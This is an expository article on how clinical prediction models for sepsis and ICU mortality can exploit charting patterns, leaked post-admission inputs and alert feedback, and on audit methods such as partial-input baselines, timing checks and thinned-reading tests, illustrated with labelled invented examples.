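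A study of emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital shows how much a model could gain from knowing whom doctors chose to test. Most of the patients had at least mildly abnormal vital signs. In the training group, 99% of the patients with sepsis had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others. A model that used only whether a patient had the test would get an AUROC of 0.75 in this group, but it would give its lowest score to every patient with sepsis whom doctors had overlooked and not tested.

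Prasad and colleagues then tried to predict sepsis from information available for nearly every patient on arrival. One model used only age, sex and the first set of vital signs. Another added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions about symptoms and earlier concerns.

| Information used | AUROC, 499 test patients | AUROC, four hospitals in later years |
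|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and first vital signs | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| The same, plus chronic illness and three questions | 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The simpler model does about as well as the lactate flag would, but it uses information from the patient's body that is available before any doctor has formed a view. It could therefore prompt a test that nobody had thought of. Prasad and colleagues suggest using it to recommend a lactate test or another check of vital signs, since it is not accurate enough for diagnosis.

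The second model depends more on staff judgement than it seems to. One of its questions is whether anyone had documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived, for example in a clinic's referral. The answer may well help an emergency doctor, as a nurse's worry helps a consultant, but it won't help if nobody has been concerned. Researchers answered the questions from notes, and busy staff might answer them less carefully.

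The sepsis definitions used by Wong et al. and Prasad et al. require cultures and antibiotics, as do two of the three used by Dutta et al. Under these definitions, an alarm that correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis staff had missed would count as a false positive. Wong et al. acknowledge that their analysis couldn't include untreated cases. The evaluations can show whether an alarm comes before staff recognise sepsis, but not whether it finds cases they never recognise.

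CONCERN has a similar weakness. A patient may get few extra checks simply because the nurse is busy, or because monitoring is unequal, as in the racial gaps that Shi and colleagues found. Signs of nurses' concern are therefore best used to raise a patient's priority, and their absence shouldn't lower it.

### When alerts change the chart

Once staff can see an alert, their responses to it affect the records that researchers use to evaluate it. An alert may lead a nurse to repeat the vital signs and a doctor to order lactate, cultures and antibiotics. Sisk and colleagues warned that the extra measurements can raise the next score. The orders can also cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis.

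Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would meet the definition of sepsis if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. Staff order these for 50% of such patients when there is no alert and for 80% when there is one. A useless alarm goes off for 100 of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random, and 10 of them are patients who would meet the definition if treated this way.

| | Patients | Recorded sepsis | Share |
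|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| No alert | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Recorded sepsis is 60% more common among patients with an alert, even though the alerts were random. This effect could make a mediocre model look better, particularly if staff act on most alerts. It wouldn't alone make a useless model look excellent, since the random alerts' AUROC is only 0.53.

Wong and colleagues recognise this problem, because staff at their four sites could see alerts from the new model. They think the effect was small, since sepsis was no more common than before and the sites had replaced one alarm with another. The stable rates are only partly reassuring, because the earlier rates already reflected the old alarm's influence, and alerts could change which patients get cultures without changing the total. The silent tests by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues are more reassuring, because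 the scores couldn't influence anyone. Their AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 lie within the range that Wong and colleagues found, although the hospitals and methods differed.

Alerts can also make an accurate model appear less accurate than it is. If an alarm correctly identifies ten patients who would otherwise die, and staff save five of them, the record will contain five apparent false alarms. A model retrained on that record may underestimate the danger of the warning signs. This problem applies to any alarm that works, and CONCERN's trial suggests that CONCERN may work.

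Nurses who know how CONCERN works might also chart more when they want a doctor's attention, or chart less to avoid an unnecessary alert. Either would change the relation between charting and risk that the model learned, though charting more might be useful in hospitals that have no button for requesting attention. The trial's results include the effects of any adaptation that happened while it was running, but they can't show what happens after staff have used the system for several years.

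Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off so that staff aren't interrupted repeatedly about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUROC of the second Epic model fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that looks false at the time, and the mute then blocks further alerts during the hours when they would matter most.

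Running a model silently avoids the feedback from alerts, but it can't show whether the alerts help patients. A trial that leaves some units without alerts, as CONCERN's did, can test this by comparing outcomes between units. If the model also runs silently in the units without alerts, researchers can measure its accuracy on charts that its alerts haven't changed.

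## Audits that separate patient physiology from the charting signal

Silent runs and trials take months and need a hospital's cooperation. Before then, anyone who has a model and its data can run faster checks by changing the model's inputs and scoring it again. These checks are mostly simple to run, but their results are easy to misread. The most basic check is to train a second model on only the pattern of measurements and compare it with the full model. Language researchers use a similar check and have argued for years about what its score means.

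### Partial-input baselines in language inference

In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. If the premise is "a man is asleep on a bench", the hypothesis "a man is awake" is a contradiction, "a man is resting" is an entailment (it must be true), and "a man is waiting for a bus" is neutral. Nobody should be able to pick the right label from the hypothesis alone.

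Two teams found that models could often predict the label without seeing the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premises from ten datasets and trained a model on the hypotheses alone. On six of the datasets, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% on SNLI with a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and traced the signal to how the hypotheses were written. Online workers had to invent three sentences for each premise, and they took shortcuts. They often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise, and replaced "dog" with "animal" to write something that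 must be true. Like hospital charts, the sentences reflected how people had produced them.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a four-step procedure: choose the part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. For a hospital chart, the part to keep is the counts, times, gaps and missing-value flags. The new model should use the same patients as the full model and be just as flexible, since a plain logistic regression can miss part of the signal, as in the pre-registered sepsis study. Age and sex belong in a separate baseline, because including them would inflate the score attributed to the measurement pattern.

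*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains that researchers call the language correlations spurious because, in principle, the label depends on both sentences. No such principle applies to a chart, where an urgent lactate order can be real evidence about a patient. A high pattern-only score therefore means that the data contain a signal a model could use, not that they are faulty.

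### Whether the full model uses the signal

Gururangan and colleagues went further and concluded that full models relied heavily on the shortcuts. They split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap fits their conclusion, but the model must also have used the premises to score 72.7% on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

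Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models ignore the premise. They took examples that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed, leaving the hypothesis, which contained the shortcut, the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the new one has the ox carrying her across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would still answer "contradiction".

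The full model got an average of 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it was mostly using the premise. But its accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, which is too low to rule out shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a sign that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't prove it.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar test to models that find mistakes in the work of AI agents. It moves one misleading cue in a record and leaves the actual mistake in place, so any change in the model's answer comes from the cue. An auditor can test a clinical model in much the same way by changing the measurement counts in a chart and leaving the values alone.

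### A pattern that scores at chance

A low score from a model given only part of the input can also mislead. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis revealed the label only in combination. A model given one of the sentences could do no better than chance, while a model given both could get every answer right without using the meaning of either.

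They also found a natural example in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In one case the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said a boy was crying. The most similar training examples had children smiling at cameras, so the model could correctly answer "contradiction" without any description of the boy's face.

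The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose 400 patients fall into four equal groups:

| Latest blood pressure | Charting | Patients | Deaths | Who they mostly are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Frequent | 100 | 30 | Patients whom staff are worried about |
| Low | Ordinary | 100 | 10 | People whose pressure is always low |
| Normal | Frequent | 100 | 5 | Patients recovering from planned surgery |
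| Normal | Ordinary | 100 | 25 | A mixture that includes dying patients on comfort care |

Of the 200 patients with frequent charting, 35 die, and so do 35 of the other 200. A model that uses only the charting pattern therefore has an AUROC of 0.50. Blood pressure alone gives 0.54. A model that can combine the two gets 0.69, because frequent charting is associated with higher mortality when blood pressure is low and lower mortality when it is normal. An auditor who checked only the pattern-only score would clear a model that depends heavily on charting. Adding the pattern to blood pressure in a logistic regression without an interaction term wouldn't reveal this dependence either, because the regression would give charting a weight of zero.

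The invented hospital with perfect laboratory results, from the section on pattern-only experiments, shows the opposite error. Its pattern-only score was 0.65, although a model could get the best possible score from the laboratory results alone.

### Taking the pattern out

An auditor can remove the measurement pattern in two ways. The first is to delete the pattern inputs and train a new model. This shows whether developers can do without those inputs but, as the Boston experiments illustrated, not whether the original model relies on them. The second is to keep the original model and make its pattern inputs uninformative, for example by giving every patient the average count or shuffling the counts between patients. If the model's performance then drops sharply, it relies on those inputs.

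The second method, shuffling, can produce impossible charts, such as a patient with no lactate tests and a lactate of 6. A model may do badly on such charts only because its training data contained nothing like them. A gentler edit is to delete some of a patient's repeated readings while keeping the first, last, highest and lowest. This greatly changes the number of readings without changing most of the summary statistics much.

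Both methods miss any part of the measurement pattern that remains in the values. Models can recognise imputed constants, and summary statistics can also carry the pattern. The standard deviation of a single reading is zero by the usual population formula, so a zero often means that staff took the measurement only once. The number of readings can also have a sizeable effect on the extremes. If a patient's systolic pressure readings vary independently around 110 with a standard deviation of 8, the lowest of 6 readings will be about 100 on average and the lowest of 96 will be about 90. Successive readings in real patients are correlated, which makes the difference smaller.

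In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) represent each intensive-care stay as a network. Each type of measurement is a node, and each reading is a link with its own time and value. A node also has six summary statistics, including the number of readings. The researchers don't impute missing values, so a patient without a lactate test has no lactate node. This is a sensible way to handle gaps, but it makes the charting pattern almost impossible to avoid, because the network's structure would still show which measurements were taken, and how often, even if the counts were deleted.

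An auditor can check for remaining charting signal by training another model on the supposedly values-only inputs to predict which tests each patient had. Some success is unavoidable, because sick patients have both abnormal values and more tests. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the inputs almost certainly contain a marker of which tests were done, such as a constant filled in for missing tests.

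### Did each input exist at prediction time?

A timing check establishes when each input would have been available to a working system. The obvious case is the diagnosis codes that hospitals finalise after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues' models predicted death almost perfectly from these codes alone, and in their logistic regression a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220. They describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Only the abdominal pain is known on the first day, but a model given the final codes also has the later diagnoses.

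The documentation for both MIMIC databases warns against using these codes to predict outcomes of the same admission, yet 37 of the 92 studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed did so. The team had looked for studies with many citations per year, so these weren't obscure papers. They didn't rerun the 37 models without the codes, so the review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each score. They suspect the problem is at least as common in research on private hospital data, but couldn't test this.

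American hospitals flag each diagnosis that was present on admission, but these flags don't show which codes a model may use, because hospitals add them after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each entry. They also want developers to set the prediction time in advance, ask clinicians and data specialists when each variable actually becomes known, and publish a short "variable availability statement".

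Uddin and colleagues found a data leak in an earlier version of their model. The model predicted death in hospital for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, but its inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay, which isn't known at hour 48. They removed that input, stopped training the model to predict length of stay, and replaced all their earlier results.

Removing the leaked input lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834 in one version of the model and from 0.840 to 0.820 in another. The researchers also changed how they scaled age and sex, so the estimate of 0.02 is rough, but it suggests that a leak's effect can be quite small. An AUROC of 0.853 for predicting death doesn't raise suspicion the way 0.97 does, so only someone who read the list of inputs would have caught this leak.

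The corrected study used only laboratory results time-stamped within the first 48 hours, but it doesn't specify whether the time stamps refer to the blood draw or the result. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, which describes models that estimate blood results between tests, uses a cruder but safer rule. To estimate a result for a given hour, the models can't use any blood gas or metabolic panel result from that hour or the one before, because it might not have reached the ward yet.

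Audits need to check the label as well as the inputs. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of research on a children's database, recommends declaring the start time and the gap between prediction and outcome, and removing inputs that come after the event. If the outcome's definition depends partly on local habits, as sepsis definitions can depend on antibiotic orders, it advises repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves them out. If a sepsis model's score falls sharply under the new definition, the model was probably predicting the antibiotic orders.

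### Changing the measuring schedule

An auditor can also leave a model unchanged and alter how often its patients appear to have been measured. Pike's thinning experiments did this by deleting readings. Deleting readings also removes physiological information, which affects every model, so the auditor needs to compare the result with that of a values-only model on the same thinned charts. Any extra drop in the full model's performance suggests that it relied on the measurement pattern.

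Calibration matters as much as ranking in these audits. If a new protocol halves every patient's measurement count, their ranking by predicted risk may hardly change, and so the AUROC may hardly change either. But a model that associates low counts with low risk will underestimate everyone's risk.

Moving a model to another database changes the measurement schedule even if no one deliberately deletes data, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, eICU has monitor readings every five minutes, while Boston's charting is hourly, so a patient could have twelve times as many heart rates in eICU. Uddin and colleagues kept only the first value in each hour to make the counts comparable, but this couldn't fix differences in what staff chose to measure. About 36% of the eICU stays had a lactate result, compared with 68% in Boston, and 65% had a coma score, compared with 99%.

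Their model's average AUROC was 0.896 on the latest Boston patients and 0.809 in eICU. A logistic regression with explicit missing-value flags fell much further, to about 0.73. Some weakness of the regression other than the flags must explain at least part of that drop, because a decision-tree model that had the same counts and could also detect missing values still reached 0.82. A change of hospital alters too many things at once to show what a model relies on, so the artificial edits are worth doing even though they are less realistic.

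### Observation windows and models of whole event streams

Restricting the observation window tests whether a score depends on events near the end of a stay. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on clinical notes, recommends repeating each analysis without the final 24 and 48 hours of every admission. It acknowledges that this test is crude, because useful warning signs are also likely to appear in the last day or two before a death. A drop in the score can therefore mean either that the model was relying on comfort-care notes or that patients weren't yet very ill at the cutoff. Ending the window when clinicians recognize the condition, as evaluators of the Epic model did, leaves the same ambiguity.

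Windows matter particularly for a newer kind of model, which learns from entire hospital records the way a language model learns from text. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies one called FlatASCEND. It turns each event into a token, such as "troponin, highest fifth", and learns to predict the next token and the time until the next event.

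The input sequence for such a model already contains the frequency and timing of measurements, so nobody has to add counts or time gaps. A patient with 96 blood pressure readings has 96 blood pressure tokens, and one with no lactate test has no lactate token. Training also leads the model to learn staff behavior, because predicting that a lactate result will come next, in twenty minutes, requires predicting a doctor's decision as well as the patient's condition. An auditor can't remove this pattern by deleting a few columns, as they might with an ordinary model, because it is built into the sequence.

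Sainsbury and colleagues tested how well the model's internal representations predict death in hospital. The "dense" representations are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a record, averaged over all events. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, converts these into a small number of active features that people may be able to interpret. The baseline only counted tokens.

| Data | Window | Token counts | Sparse features | Dense representations |
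|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 48 hours | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.914 |
| MIMIC-IV | Full stay | 0.945 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| eICU | 48 hours | 0.827 | 0.871 | 0.880 |
| eICU | Full stay | 0.855 | 0.998 | 0.967 |

The researchers treat the full-stay AUROCs as contaminated, and the table supports this. The sparse features appear almost perfect on whole stays but do worse than counting tokens on the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV. The researchers mention removing the token that marks a death for the counting baseline, but not for the other two methods. If those methods still had the token in the full stays, that would also help explain the AUROC of 0.997.

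The 48-hour window may not be completely safe either, because the researchers don't mention excluding patients who died within it, and for those patients the window includes their last hours. Such deaths aren't rare. In MIMIC-IV, Uddin and colleagues counted 1,994 first intensive-care stays that ended in death before 48 hours, compared with roughly 4,200 deaths among patients who stayed longer. They excluded the early deaths, so their results apply only to patients still in intensive care at hour 48.

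Token counting reached 0.864 on MIMIC-IV, not far below the 0.914 of a model with 14.5 million parameters. Most laboratory tokens also record whether the result was high or low, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of measurement patterns. Removing the result level, so that "troponin, highest fifth" becomes "troponin", would give a cleaner baseline with little extra work. The current comparison suggests that simple counts contain most of the predictive information, but it doesn't show whether that information is about patients or staff.

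Examining the model's internal features can't yet show whether it relies on patient physiology or on charting. One feature responded to three kinds of sedative and painkiller typically given to patients on ventilators, which is a record of treatment. Another responded to high troponin together with high white cell counts, which is closer to physiology. But only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training, so an audit based on individual features could reach a different conclusion after each training run.

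Event-stream models can also make predictions by simulation. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains that a model might generate 100 possible futures for a patient and report a 60% risk of readmission if the patient is readmitted in 60 of them. Those futures include what staff do next, so the percentage depends on staff behaving as they did in the training data.

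Stanford HAI proposes reporting five things about such models: performance on rare and common events, calibration, how often the model fails to complete a timeline, whether it relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and how it performs on very different patients without retraining. The last two come closest to testing whether a model relies on the measurement pattern, but neither fully tests this. A model could pass a check for discharge codes and still depend on how often nurses took blood pressures. Testing on different patients doesn't necessarily test different charting habits, because the two can vary independently between hospitals. Both checks would be more useful if they included a baseline that uses only the measurement pattern and a test with a changed measuring schedule.

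### What reporting guidance asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main current guidance on reporting clinical prediction models. Several of its 27 items concern measurement. Researchers should define every input, including how and when it was measured, and describe how much data was missing and how they handled it. They should identify differences in the inputs between the training and test data. For a new model, they should also explain what users should do when an input is unavailable or of poor quality.

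A careful reader can learn a lot from a paper that does all this, but the checklist covers when inputs were measured, not when they became available. It covers how researchers handled missing data, but not why the data were missing or whether the model uses their absence as a signal. It has no item on how often staff took each measurement and doesn't require a pattern-only baseline. A study could satisfy the item on timing by reporting that its inputs were codes assigned after discharge, even though no hospital could use the model.

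This is partly by design, as Collins and colleagues say the guidance covers how to report research, doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and isn't a tool for judging quality. Ramadan and colleagues' availability statement would fill the gap on timing in a few sentences. A table of measurement counts for patients with and without the outcome, at each hospital, would fill much of the remaining gap.

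### An audit of an invented mortality model

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts, 24 hours after admission to intensive care, whether the patient will later die in hospital. Everyone in the test set is still in intensive care at hour 24. The inputs are the latest, lowest and highest values of 30 measurements, with the median in place of missing ones, plus the number of times staff took each measurement. The developers report an AUROC of 0.88. An auditor gets these results:

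| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model as reported | 0.88 |
| Retrained without inputs unavailable at hour 24 | 0.85 |
| Pattern-only model | 0.74 |
| Values-only model | 0.84 |
| Corrected model, every count set to the average | 0.79 |
| Corrected model, retrained to predict at hour 12 | 0.81 |
| Values-only model, retrained to predict at hour 12 | 0.80 |
| Corrected model, readings thinned to one every four hours | 0.78 |
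| Values-only model, same thinned readings | 0.83 |
| Vital signs only, trained and tested on the thinned readings | 0.80 |

The timing check comes first because a leak would distort every later check. The auditor found that some blood results had arrived after hour 24, and that a field for ventilator treatment had been filled in at discharge. The developers can no longer claim a score of 0.88, because the score changed without these inputs. Even if it had stayed the same, they would have to remove the inputs because the working system won't have them.

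The pattern-only score of 0.74 shows only that charting at this hospital predicts death. A score of 0.50 wouldn't have ruled out a charting signal in the model, because the charting pattern can be predictive in combination with other variables, as in the blood pressure example. The auditor would still have needed to compare flexible models with and without the pattern.

The values-only model's AUROC is only 0.01 lower, so the hospital can do without the explicit counts. If it had scored 0.76, the hospital would have had to choose between a weaker model and one that depends on local charting. The original model still relies quite heavily on the counts, since setting every count to the average lowers its AUROC by 0.06. Its developers therefore can't use the values-only model's small loss to argue that their own model ignores them. If the original model's AUROC had stayed at 0.85, the auditor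 could say that the explicit counts hardly matter to the ranking, but would still have to check whether the model was detecting imputed medians.

Predicting at hour 12 lowers both models' scores by 0.04, so there is no sign that the full model depends especially on a burst of charting in the second half of the day. Such dependence would be the most likely explanation if the full model had lost 0.10 and the values-only model 0.04. Neither result would show whether the model detects a problem before clinicians recognize it, which needs a separate test that cuts off the data at the first relevant orders.

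With thinned readings, the corrected model loses 0.07 and the values-only model 0.01. The corrected model's average predicted risk also falls from 12% to 7%, even though the same patients die, because the model predicts lower risk when there are fewer readings. If the hospital changes its charting protocol, it shouldn't keep using the corrected model, at least not without retraining it. If both models had performed as well on the thinned charts as on the original ones, the hospital could conclude that the full model tolerates this change. It still couldn't conclude that the model tolerates a change in which patients staff decide to test, because deleting readings at regular intervals doesn't simulate that.

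Charting affects the last row least, because nearly every patient has vital signs and, after thinning, about the same number of readings. This leaves few gaps to fill and makes the extremes comparable. The AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best-supported estimate of how well patients' physiology can predict outcomes, although treatment also affects vital signs. The further 0.04 in the values-only model probably comes partly from real laboratory results and partly from knowing who had the tests. The auditor can't tell how much comes from each without making assumptions about the untested patients.
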